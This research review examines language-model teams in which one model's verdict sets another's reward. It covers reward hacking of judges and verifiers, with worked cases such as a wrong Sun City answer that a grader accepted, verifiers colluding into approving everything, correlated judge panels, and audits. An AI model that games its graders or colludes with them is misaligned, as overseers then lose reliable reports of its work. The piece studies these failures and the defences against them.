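# Subagents gaming co-trained critics and verifiers in language-model teams

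## Language-model teams in which one model grades another

A language-model team is a group of models, or copies of one model, that split a job. One member writes a solution, another checks it, and sometimes another rewrites it. Developers train some of these teams by reinforcement learning, and in some cases a member's reward is based solely on the score another member gives its work. The graded member can raise that score by doing better work or by producing work that the grader wrongly accepts. The latter is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing the intended task better.

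*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (Wang, 2026) describes training a model with half a billion parameters on grade-school word problems while a model with three billion parameters graded its solutions. The grader's score was the reward, so training pushed the small model towards whatever scored well. In one problem, Willowdale has 2,000 people, Roseville has 500 fewer than three times as many, and Sun City has 1,000 more than twice as many as Roseville. The correct answer for Sun City is 12,000. At training step 22 the small model answered 1,550, having worked out 3 × 2,000 − 500 as 550, left out the doubling, and changed Roseville to "Riceville". The grader, which was given the problem and the solution but no reference answer, scored this solution 0.68 out of 1, where 0.24 was enough for acceptance. Two attempts from before the training, also wrong, had scored 0.15 (for the answer 7,000,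 rejected) and 0.32 (for 14,500, accepted), so the answer furthest from the correct one got the highest score. Wang picked this case by hand as a typical one.

The generator is the model that produces the answer, proof or program. A judge is any model whose verdict becomes another model's reward, like the grader in Wang's experiment. A verifier decides whether the generator's work is correct, and is also a judge if its verdict feeds into the generator's reward. A critic writes objections for others to read but does not set a reward. A refiner rewrites the answer after reading the comments.

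One model can hold several of these roles. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) use the same weights with different prompts for the generator and the critic, and a weaker model as the judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) has one model both write and grade the answers.

### How a verdict changes a model

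In supervised training a model learns to reproduce text it is given, whereas in reinforcement learning it writes its own answers. Each answer is scored, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from human preferences, another AI system or a program that checks the result. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) covers all three. The update uses the score regardless of where it came from, so if a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question both receive 0.9, the score provides no basis for favoring the right one.

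Wang used group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes several answers to the same question (eight, in Wang's runs) and each answer gets a reward. The method then compares each answer with its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Older methods train a second network to estimate how well an answer should score, whereas GRPO takes that baseline from the group's scores, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains. The second network is also usually called a "critic", but it is unrelated to the kind of critic that writes objections.

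The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that GRPO values an answer only relative to other answers to the same prompt. If the three Sun City answers had been in one group (they were not, since two of them predate the training), their average score would have been about 0.38. Training would have made 1,550 more likely, because it scored 0.30 above the average, and made 14,500 and 7,000 less likely, because they scored below it. The model would have moved towards a wrong answer, with no right answer in the group. If the same group were scored against the reference answer, all three answers would get zero, so none would differ from the average and the group would not push the model in any direction.

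*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, DPO, that trains a model on pairs of answers instead of scores. Each pair contains two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one a person preferred. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order affect the weights more. DPO does not require training a separate reward model.

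Zhou uses the model's own verdicts in place of a person's. The model writes four answers to a question and grades them, and the training code then pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one. DPO trains the model to favor the accepted answer, even if it is wrong.

### Who pays whom

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys how researchers reward language-model teams and sorts the rewards into eight families, such as rewards shared by the whole team and rewards for a particular role. For understanding gaming, it is more useful to sort teams by where each member's reward comes from and whether training uses correct answers anywhere, which gives four arrangements.

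Training can reward every role using reference answers, unit tests or other checks that establish correctness without a model's opinion. MALT, a team of generator, verifier and refiner, works this way. The verifier in such a team may still be wrong and mislead its teammates, but the generator gets no reward for persuading it. The check itself can have faults. Wang's answer parser looked for a marked final answer and otherwise took the last number in the text, so it read a correct solution ending "240 oysters in 2 hours" as the answer 2. A generator could in principle learn to exploit a bug like that in the program, but doing so wouldn't involve gaining a teammate's approval.

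The generator's reward can come from a frozen judge, whose weights do not change while the generator trains against it. Wang uses this setup, as do Kenton and colleagues, whose judge votes eight times on each solution. In their experiments, the generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour and the critic's reward is the remaining share, apart from penalties for length and format. They use known answers only to measure the results.

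In a third arrangement, the verifier provides some or all of the generator's reward. The verifier is rewarded for judging the generator's work correctly, as measured against known answers. This is a form of co-training, which means updating the generator and the model that grades or criticizes it during the same run. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) lists one such system, RL Tango, which trains the generator and verifier together.

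Finally, the members can reward one another without any known answers. In Zhou's experiment, which is about the smallest version possible, one model answers, grades the answers and trains on its own grades.

A subagent (a model that does one part of a job under another's direction) can gain by pleasing the level above whenever a model's verdict enters its reward. This applies to every arrangement except the one in which all the models are rewarded according to known answers. The gain depends on the judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If that rate were zero, only right answers would win approval, but real judges' rates are some way above zero. *SLMJury* (2026) found that roughly 60–65% of the mistakes made by the three best small judges it tested were acceptances of wrong answers, and the rest were rejections of right ones. The figure doesn't measure how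 often the judges made mistakes, but it does mean that a subagent can sometimes win approval for a wrong answer even from a fairly good judge.

Whether a generator can keep exploiting such an error depends on how the team is trained. A frozen judge will accept the same wrong answer throughout training. A verifier that loses reward for accepting wrong answers can learn to reject them if its training keeps up with the generator's. When the models' rewards come only from one another, no outside signal corrects the verifier, and if both sides earn more by agreeing, they can do so by agreeing on a wrong answer.

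It is hard to tell which arrangement commercial products use. Moonshot AI reports that its Kimi K2.6 system coordinates up to 300 subagents, and Zhang treats the Kimi series as the clearest public example of trained coordination. Zhang found public descriptions of parallel agents or subagents in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, but none that disclosed whether their coordination is trained with reinforcement learning. The evidence on gaming therefore comes mostly from research set-ups.

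The worry that a team can pass on its own mistakes comes partly from iterated amplification, a training method that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* for tasks too hard for a person to judge. A person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model trains to predict the combined result, and the cycle repeats with the improved copies. No external reward guides the process, so a mistake in the team's answer becomes a training target, and the models in the next team may have learned it. The method worked on five toy problems, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. Christiano and colleagues expected no incentives or politics to manage among the copies, because each trains only to solve the problem it receives. That is reasonable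 when the model imitates the team, a version that *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls imitative amplification. But Christiano and colleagues also suspected that many important applications would instead learn a reward function from the team and train the model to maximize it. A copy trained that way does have something to gain from the team's approval.

### Overoptimization and sycophancy

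Overoptimization means training against an imperfect reward past the point where true performance begins to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of this effect. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labelers. Its scores were treated as the true, or "gold", reward and supplied the labels for training smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked both the gold scores and the smaller models' scores. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

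For reinforcement learning the gold score followed a simple curve,

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where *d* measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) The constant α sets how quickly true performance improves early on, and β sets how fast the gains drain away. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at log *d* = α/β − 1. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so one could optimize against them for longer before things got worse. A larger language model, on the other hand, did not overoptimize noticeably more than a smaller one, though the comparison covered only two sizes.

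DPO has the same problem even though it drops the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a substitute for ground truth.

Gao and colleagues also considered retraining the reward model as the language model changes, which is close to the question of whether it helps to train the grader too. Their curve predicts that splitting the same distance into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold score. This is a calculation rather than an experiment, and it assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that each new reward model gets fresh human feedback. The benefit comes from that feedback, which a team whose members only grade one another doesn't receive.

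A widening judge–truth gap, the judge's acceptance rate minus the true rate of correct answers, would show that the judge's approval is diverging from the truth. In the runs that produced the Sun City answer, the judge's acceptance of held-out solutions rose from 0.57 to 0.91 over 150 steps while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25, so the gap grew from 0.24 to 0.66. Wang does not call this overoptimization in the sense of Gao and colleagues, because accuracy never rose before it fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does not require that initial rise and counts any regime in which true reward strictly decreases as proxy reward increases. "Reward hacking" is the safer term for the Sun City runs, and it also covers cases where the gap widens while accuracy stays flat.

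Measuring the gap requires known answers, even when training doesn't use them, which is why Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics. If the judge is also changing, the gap can widen because the generator has found more of the judge's errors or because the judge has become more lenient. Re-scoring the answers with a frozen copy of the original judge, as Zhou did, distinguishes these two causes.

Sycophancy is saying what the reader or grader will approve of at the expense of what is correct. Kenton and colleagues list it, along with bragging and misleading the user, among the behaviours that a flawed reward tends to reinforce. Human graders may reward it as well as models. Zhou cites 2023 work by Sharma and colleagues in which both people and preference models favoured convincingly written responses over correct ones.

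Evidence of sycophancy has to show deference or flattery towards the grader. A generator might drop a correct answer after the verifier wrongly objects to it, praise the verifier's judgement, or adopt an opinion because the prompt attributes it to the grader. The cleanest test keeps the problem fixed, varies the opinion attributed to the grader, and checks whether the answer changes to match. A widening judge–truth gap alone cannot establish sycophancy. The Sun City solution, for example, is short and fluent and ends in the expected format, but its arithmetic is wrong and it contains no flattery.

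## What theory predicts when approval is the reward

### What the gap is made of

A judge can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, and the two mistakes pull the judge–truth gap in opposite directions. Let *a* be the generator's accuracy, *f* the judge's false-positive rate and *m* its false-negative rate, meaning the share of right answers it rejects. Then

acceptance = *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

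and subtracting *a* gives the decomposition that Zhou uses:

gap = (1 − *a*)*f* − *a* *m*.

Since *f* is at most 1, the gap is at most 1 − *a*, the generator's error rate. The gap can reach 0.8 for a generator that is wrong 80% of the time, but only 0.05 for one that is wrong 5% of the time.

Before any training, Zhou's four-billion-parameter model got 0.209 of the test problems right with extended reasoning off. As judge, the same model accepted 0.964 of the right answers and 0.651 of the wrong ones. The formula gives 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716, which matches the acceptance rate Zhou measured. Acceptance therefore exceeded accuracy by 0.507, out of a possible 0.791, before the generator had learned anything from the judge.

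The bound holds because a judge cannot accept more than 100% of answers, so no experiment could break it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. An experiment can show how close the gap comes to the bound. Dividing the gap by 1 − *a* gives a minimum for the judge's false-positive rate. Wang's final gap of 0.66, at an accuracy of 0.25, means that the judge was by then accepting at least 88% of wrong answers. A small gap is less informative, because a bad judge can also produce one. If half the answers are right and the judge misjudges 40% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, the gap is zero.

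### Solving or persuading

An invented example shows when a generator gains from the judge's errors. Suppose the generator can work in two styles. "Solving" puts effort into the problem and is right 60% of the time, while "persuading" puts effort into looking right and is right 30% of the time. The judge accepts 95% of correct work in either style, but it accepts 30% of the wrong work from solving and 90% of the wrong work from persuading.

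approval when solving = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.69

approval when persuading = 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.915

Training on approval favors persuading, which halves accuracy and widens the gap from 0.09 to 0.615. As long as the generator produces some answers in each style, the updates reinforce the persuasive ones, even if it has no plan to deceive.

If retraining lowers only *f*, the judge's false-positive rate on persuasive work, persuading stops earning more reward than solving when 0.285 + 0.7*f* drops below 0.69, at *f* ≈ 0.58. The judge can still be accepting more than half of the persuasive wrong answers at that point. Persuasion's advantage comes from the difference in false-positive rates between the two styles. A judge that accepted 90% of wrong work in both styles would give solving 0.93 and persuading 0.915, so even a very lenient judge could still slightly favor solving. A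 judge's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether training against it will go wrong.

Real training shifts probability between answers gradually. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), work out when that shift does harm. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. If *p* is the acceptance rate and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong, accuracy is *p*(1 − *q*), and it changes at the rate

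(1 − *q*) × (rise in *p*) − *p* × (rise in *q*).

Reward and accuracy diverge when the second term is larger. In the simplest case, the model can give a correct answer, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, or a wrong answer that it rejects. Of the two accepted answers, the one that is already more probable becomes even more probable relative to the other, although both earn the same reward. In larger models the answers share parameters, so an update that favors correct answers over rejected ones may favor the accepted errors even more, or it may make them less likely.

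How accuracy changes depends a good deal on the share of accepted answers that are wrong at the start. In Moya and colleagues' simulations, the verifier initially accepted two-thirds of answers. Accuracy rose throughout when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell throughout when half were. In the invented example, that share is about 17% for solving and 69% for persuading.

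### Whether retraining catches up

The example assumed that retraining lowers the false-positive rate. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), give reasons to doubt that it always does. They study a reward model that developers retrain on the generator's latest outputs. Standard methods update the generator as though the reward model were fixed, ignoring how the generator's current outputs affect later versions of the reward model. The generator moves toward outputs that the reward model scores too highly, those outputs become the new training data, and retraining can reinforce the error.

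They derive the term that standard training leaves out. In a simplified form, for a reward model trained on squared error, it adds this to the reward for an output *y*:

−(*r*(*y*) − *U*(*y*)) × ‖∇*r*(*y*)‖²

*r* is the reward model's score, *U* is the true value, and ‖∇*r*‖² measures how far retraining on the output *y* would move that output's score. The term penalizes overrated outputs, and the penalty is largest where retraining would correct the score fastest.

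In one of their simulations, the reward model was trained with true values as labels, yet the generator still approached the best output and then drifted away from it. This was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true values, and a larger one could help substantially. So correct labels may not be enough. A verifier that lacks the capacity to tell persuasive errors from sound work won't get from 0.9 to 0.58, however many labels it is trained on. Gao and colleagues assumed this problem didn't arise when they calculated the benefit from retraining.

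The evidence from language models is more limited. With a one-billion-parameter generator and another model judging the answers, the corrected method won 440 comparisons against standard training, lost 256 and tied 121. A version that estimated the reward model's error from its recent changes won 242 and lost 201. The derivation also assumes that the reward model's training has a single best solution, which does not hold in general for large neural networks. Finally, the correction requires *U*, and if a teammate's verdict is used instead, the generator is steered towards that verdict, including any errors in it.

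### Four ways to pay the verifier

The verifier's incentive to catch errors depends on how it is rewarded. Suppose the generator in the example has settled on persuasion, so 30% of its work is correct. The table shows the verifier's reward under four rules if it approves everything, rejects everything, or approves exactly the correct work.

| What the verifier earns | Approves everything | Rejects everything | Approves only correct work |
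|---|---|---|---|
| Share of its verdicts that are right | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| The team's approval rate | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Rate of agreement with a second verifier that behaves the same way | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share of the generator's work that it rejects | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Only rewarding accuracy gives the highest reward to a verifier that separates right answers from wrong ones, and this requires known answers. If the verifier can't tell them apart, approving everything may still earn the most under this rule. When the generator is right 60% of the time, approving everything earns 0.60 and rejecting everything earns 0.40. When the generator switches to persuading the verifier, rejecting everything earns more. *CoVerRL* (2026) reports this kind of collapse in a comparison system that took its labels from majority votes, where the verifier ended up rejecting nearly all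 correct solutions. Balancing the right and wrong examples prevented the collapse.

How accuracy is rewarded also matters. In *V1* (2026), one model writes programs and scores them, and tests determine both rewards. When the model earned partial credit for scores near the correct verdict, it learned to give every program a safe 0.5, so the developers rewarded only scores within 0.2 of that verdict. They also found that training the model to score pairs of wrong programs could lead it to write empty or trivially wrong ones, which are easy to judge.

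Rewarding the verifier with the team's approval rate is the worst of the four. Approving everything gives both members the maximum reward, so neither can gain by changing its behavior. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes this as "always-yes collapse" in a model that grades itself, where a better generator and a laxer verifier raise the same objective and training cannot distinguish them. Without safeguards, the model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell by about 19 points over 400 steps. Once the collapse is complete, every candidate gets the same reward, as *Sci-CoE* (2026) notes, so the generator stops learning. Economists have long studied a similar problem in organizations. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, argued that coalitions inside a hierarchy can considerably reduce supervisory effort.

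Paying verifiers to agree with each other can lead them all to give the same report whatever the quality of the work, although it looks safer because an honest verifier would expect another honest verifier to agree with it. Economists study such schemes under the name peer prediction. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) prove that "everyone gives the same report" is always an equilibrium of the simplest scheme, which pays 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. They also give a worked example of how graders might reach that equilibrium. Each grader's impression of a piece of work combines a shared part with private noise, and the grader should report "high" if the impression exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and a grader's impression is 0.11. Some of that 0.11 is probably noise, so the grader sees only a 48% chance that the other's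 impression exceeds 0.1, and reports "low" to match. Other graders near the threshold do the same, which raises the effective threshold to 0.13, then 0.16, until everyone reports "low" about everything. A threshold below zero drifts down instead, until everyone reports "high" about everything. Only a threshold of exactly zero, the average impression, stays where it is, and any small error starts it drifting.

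Frongillo and colleagues don't model the generator that produces the work. A generator rewarded for approval would presumably make its work look better, which would lift the average impression above a fixed threshold. In their model, graders drift towards approving everything when the average impression is above that threshold.

Better payment rules exist. According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), early schemes had uninformative equilibria that paid better than honesty. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) showed that, when graders' impressions take only two values, a modified payment can make honesty pay more than any other equilibrium. Other schemes subtract a penalty based on how often graders give the same reports on unrelated tasks, so graders gain nothing by approving everything. But these rules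 reward graders for any information they share, even if it has nothing to do with quality. Two graders could match perfectly by judging each essay on its first word, and two verifiers that both respond to confident prose would match very well. Checking a random sample of reports against the truth would address this, but it would again require known answers.

The remaining option is to reward the verifier for defeating the generator. This rules out blanket approval but encourages blanket rejection, which is equally useless for training. The rule makes more sense for a critic that has to convince someone else. Kenton and colleagues' critic does not cast the votes that determine its reward, so it cannot win simply by saying no. A verifier whose verdict is final needs a reward tied to the truth. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021)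 does this by rewarding the verifier for accuracy and only the generator for acceptance.

### A judge that commits to its own answer first

A judge can provide some protection without known answers if it writes down its own answer before using the generator's and accepts only when the two match exactly. Such a judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Under Zhou's independence bound, its false-positive rate is therefore at most 1 minus its accuracy on the problems the generator got wrong.

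Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate should be at most about 0.07 if it solves them independently. Zhou tried two instructions on a sample of 128 problems, using a generator that had already trained on the judge's verdicts. The judge could see the generator's solution both times. Telling the judge to work out the answer before scoring left its false-positive rate at 0.719, while requiring it to write "My answer:" and an answer before making any comparison lowered the rate to 0.012. The 0.719 rate is about ten times the maximum for independent solving, so the judge was not solving independently under the first instruction. From the excess, Zhou calculates that at least 1.2 bits of information passed from the generator's answer to the judge's. This calculation assumes that the judge solved each problem and then compared answers, but a judge that skipped the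 solving would produce the same 0.719 rate.

Zhou warns that the bound loosens if the two models' errors are strongly correlated. The bound depends on the judge's error rate "on the problems that the generator got wrong", and those problems may be hard for the judge as well. Suppose a judge errs on 7% of all problems and the generator gets every one of those wrong too. If the generator misses 79% of problems in total, the ceiling rises only from 0.07 to 0.09. If it misses 10%, the ceiling is 0.70, so the judge could accept most of the generator's few errors. Even so, accepted errors cannot exceed 7% of all answers, because each one requires the judge to be wrong. For a strong generator, the bound guarantees a small gap but very little about the judge's ability to catch the generator's remaining errors.

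The other conditions are more restrictive in practice. The judge has to be able to do the task. In a programming test where the judge chose one of 16 candidate programs, committing first cut the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a judge with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Exact matching also needs a short final answer, which proofs and essays do not have. The ceiling is also only as stable as the judge's accuracy. If the judge trains alongside the generator and is rewarded for agreeing with it, the judge could learn to commit to the generator's most common mistakes.

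### Why a panel shares its members' errors

An alternative is to ask several judges. If three judges each accept 30% of wrong answers and err independently, all three will accept the same wrong answer only 2.7% of the time. If they all respond to the same surface cues, the figure could be as high as 30%.

Zhou formalizes this with a shared signal *s*, the plausibility of a wrong answer. Each judge's chance of accepting the answer rises with *s*, and given *s* the judges decide independently. If the panel combines verdicts by a rule in which an extra "accept" never causes a rejection, such as majority vote or unanimity, its chance of accepting also rises with *s* and approaches 1 wherever every judge's chance does. Under unanimity, the panel's false-positive rate is at least the product of its members' rates. So a generator that learns to raise *s* gets past all such panels.

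Zhou's measurements fit the assumption of a shared signal. On one training seed, three judges from different model families accepted 0.906, 0.568 and 0.918 of the trained generator's wrong answers. If their errors were independent, all three would have accepted about 0.47 of the wrong answers. They actually accepted 0.55, so requiring unanimity was hardly better than using the strictest judge alone. The judges' errors were also dependent before training, when their individual rates were 0.651, 0.480 and 0.764. Independence would then have given a unanimous acceptance rate of 0.24, but the actual rate was 0.438.

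A formula in *Sci-CoE* puts a number on the diminishing returns. If *M* judges each have error rate ε and their errors have pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of their average verdict is

ε(1 − ε)/*M* × [1 + (*M* − 1)ρ].

As *M* grows, the variance levels off at ε(1 − ε)ρ, which is what 1/ρ independent judges would give. Zhou's three judges had correlations between 0.29 and 0.38 on wrong answers. With correlations that high, even an unlimited number of judges would give about the same variance as three independent ones.

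Panels can still help. A unanimous panel never accepts more than its strictest member does, and on Zhou's programming problems it accepted 16% of wrong programs, while the strictest judge accepted 26%. The proof covers only judges whose acceptance rises with the same signal, so judges with complementary blind spots could jointly accept wrong answers less often than if their errors were independent. The assumptions also don't cover a member that runs the program or solves the problem, because it doesn't judge by plausibility.

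*JURY-RL* (2026) tests this kind of check by translating answers into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. Of the answers the Lean check accepted, 84.5% were correct, compared with 75.9% for a model judge. Lean's core should almost never accept a false proof, and the remaining errors came from the steps that prepare its input. However, the Lean check accepted only 88.0% of correct answers, while the model judge accepted 96.1%.

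### What audits add

Moya and colleagues prove that a team cannot guarantee detection of gaming from its training logs alone, even by watching for signs such as a suspiciously fast rise in approval. Suppose there are two worlds with the same verifier, one where every accepted answer is right and one where some are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so the generator gets the same rewards, makes the same updates and leaves the same record. A monitor that uses only this record must raise the alarm in both worlds or in neither. For the same reason, the team cannot use the record to identify which accepted answers are wrong, or to guarantee a correction that reduces errors without also reducing correct answers.

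The proofs assume a fixed verifier. The argument seems to also apply to a verifier that trains only on the team's own verdicts, since its training data still contains no independent information about which answers are correct. It does not apply to a monitor with its own information about the task, such as Zhou's commit-first judge, which gets that information from its ability to solve the problems.

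In Moya and colleagues' method, an auditor reveals whether some of the accepted answers are correct. Training then adds a push against the audited errors, minus any part that would change the overall acceptance rate. Because that rate stays steady, any fall in accepted errors must come with a rise in correct answers. The method guarantees this improvement only if the audits cover every accepted error the model might produce and the push is stronger than the pressure from the verifier's reward.

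They tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code, and the verifier checked only the last two of the twelve resulting digits. Every prompt included a hint with the correct ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always passed. The model had seen demonstrations of correct work, hint-copying and rejected work. Averages over five runs on test prompts were:

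| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO on the verifier's reward | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with every accepted answer audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with a quarter of accepted answers audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |

The final gap without audits was 0.972, which exceeds Zhou's working ceiling of 1 minus the *starting* accuracy (0.695). That ceiling is safe to use only while accuracy holds steady, as it roughly did in Zhou's experiments, but here training made it collapse.

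Auditing a quarter of accepted answers took about 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. The adjustment that protects the acceptance rate mattered less than the labels. Training against audited errors without that adjustment ended at 98.4% correct with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter, though more slowly. The setting favored audits because there was one obvious exploit, which the researchers had taught the model, and the audit labels were always right. A generator with many rare exploits would be harder to cover with 72 labels.

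### Adding checks

Further checks make gaming harder, but a wrong answer that passes all of them still earns as much as a right one. Suppose the team in the invented example adds a check that catches half of the wrong work the judge approves. Solving now earns 0.63 and persuading 0.60, so the generator goes back to solving. A new style that is right 30% of the time and gets 60% of its wrong work past both checks would earn 0.705, and training would favor it once the generator happened to produce it. Longer training makes that more likely. The generator also gets a verdict on every attempt, while the verifier can learn which approved answers were wrong only when someone labels them.

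A team can tolerate beatable checks if beating them is harder than doing the task, which depends on the task. On problems where attempts to solve succeed 10% of the time, solving would earn about 0.23 under the same two checks, while persuading would earn 0.475 even if it were right only 5% of the time. Stricter checks narrow that difference slowly. The generator would have another way to earn reward if it received some for correctly reporting that it cannot solve a problem, provided the team can verify the report.

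## Experiments with a judge that is not trained

If a judge's weights stay fixed, any change in how much work it accepts must come from the generator. Experiments with frozen judges measure what a generator does when its judge cannot adapt, which makes them the natural comparison for co-training.

### Twelve pairings of generator and judge

Wang trained two Qwen2.5 generators, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems that includes the Sun City question. After first learning to imitate 2,000 worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. Wang then tested them in 12 pairings with eight frozen judges from four model families, running each pairing two to four times. The judge read a problem and a solution and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was correct. The generator's reward depended on how strongly the judge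 leaned towards "Yes".

The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang logged it. Held-out accuracy, averaged over each pairing's runs, rose by no more than 0.04 at any checkpoint. The table gives the results for the smaller generator after 150 steps. "Judge quality" is the AUC measured before training began, which is the probability that the judge scored a random right answer above a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

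| Source of the reward | Judge quality | Acceptance, start → step 150 | Accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 0.76 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.83 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.33 → 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.76 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.84 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.33 → 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
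| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Known answers, no judge | – | – | 0.33 → 0.32 |

With the smallest OLMo judge, the judge–truth gap ended at 0.98, the largest possible for a generator that is right 2% of the time.

The last row comes from a control in which Wang kept the training recipe but replaced the judge's score with a check against the reference answer. On a larger test of 500 problems, this change raised the 1.5-billion-parameter generator's accuracy by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judge's reward seems to be why that model failed to improve in the main runs. The smaller generator gained only 0.022, with an interval that includes zero, so its failure to improve may have more to do with the short training run than with the judges. The short run doesn't seem to explain the steep falls in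 the table, however, because accuracy stayed near 0.33 when known answers set the reward. Zhou ran a similar control with DPO, and known answers again raised accuracy slightly without inflating the judge's acceptance.

Accuracy on the training samples rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, but most of the rise came from the samples settling on answers that the model already favored, not from learning. During training the generator picks words at random according to their probabilities, whereas Wang's held-out test took the most probable word each time. After 50 steps under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger generator's random samples were right 23 percentage points more often on the held-out problems, but its accuracy when taking the most probable word improved by only 3.5 points, which is within the noise. The samples also settled this way early in the runs with known answers, so it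 isn't a sign of gaming.

The accepted errors look like ordinary student mistakes. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger generator correctly calculated 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the best in the study, scored this solution 0.82 and accepted it. Wang examined 220 accepted answers from 11 pairings and found that the first error was a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. The accepted wrong answers were no longer than the rejected ones, and usually shorter, so the generators had not simply learned to pad their answers.

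### Judge quality and the gap in ability

Some judges held out better than others. Kenton and colleagues, whose single-player baseline also gained reward while losing accuracy, write that the problem worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the generator. If so, the gap in ability between the two models is what matters. Another possible explanation is that the judge's own quality matters, whichever model it is grading.

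Wang measured the damage as how far the false-positive rate had risen from its starting value towards 1, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the judge accepts every wrong answer. With the smaller generator, damage to the three Qwen judges levelled off at 0.98, 0.82 and 0.37, from the smallest judge to the largest. The larger judge also did better within the Llama and OLMo families. Size was a poor predictor of damage across families, though. Among the 7- and 8-billion-parameter judges, damage levelled off at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

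To test the gap account, Wang compared pairings in which it makes a clear prediction. The gap was defined as

gap in ability = logit(judge quality) − logit(generator accuracy),

where logit(*x*) = log(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge was further ahead of the small generator (a gap of 2.40) than the 7-billion-parameter judge was ahead of the large one (1.49). If the gap set the pace, the first judge should have lasted at least as long. Instead its damage reached 0.3 after about 17 steps, compared with 45 for the second judge, and levelled off about twice as high. A second comparison came out the same way.

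These comparisons count against the gap account, but the full set of 12 pairings cannot settle the question. The study has only two generators, so the gap is the judge's quality on the logit scale minus one of two constants, and a better judge usually has a larger gap. Final damage had a rank correlation of −0.69 with judge quality and −0.30 with the gap, but the 95% interval for the difference between those correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. That interval is too narrow because it treats the pairings as independent, although they share judges and generators.

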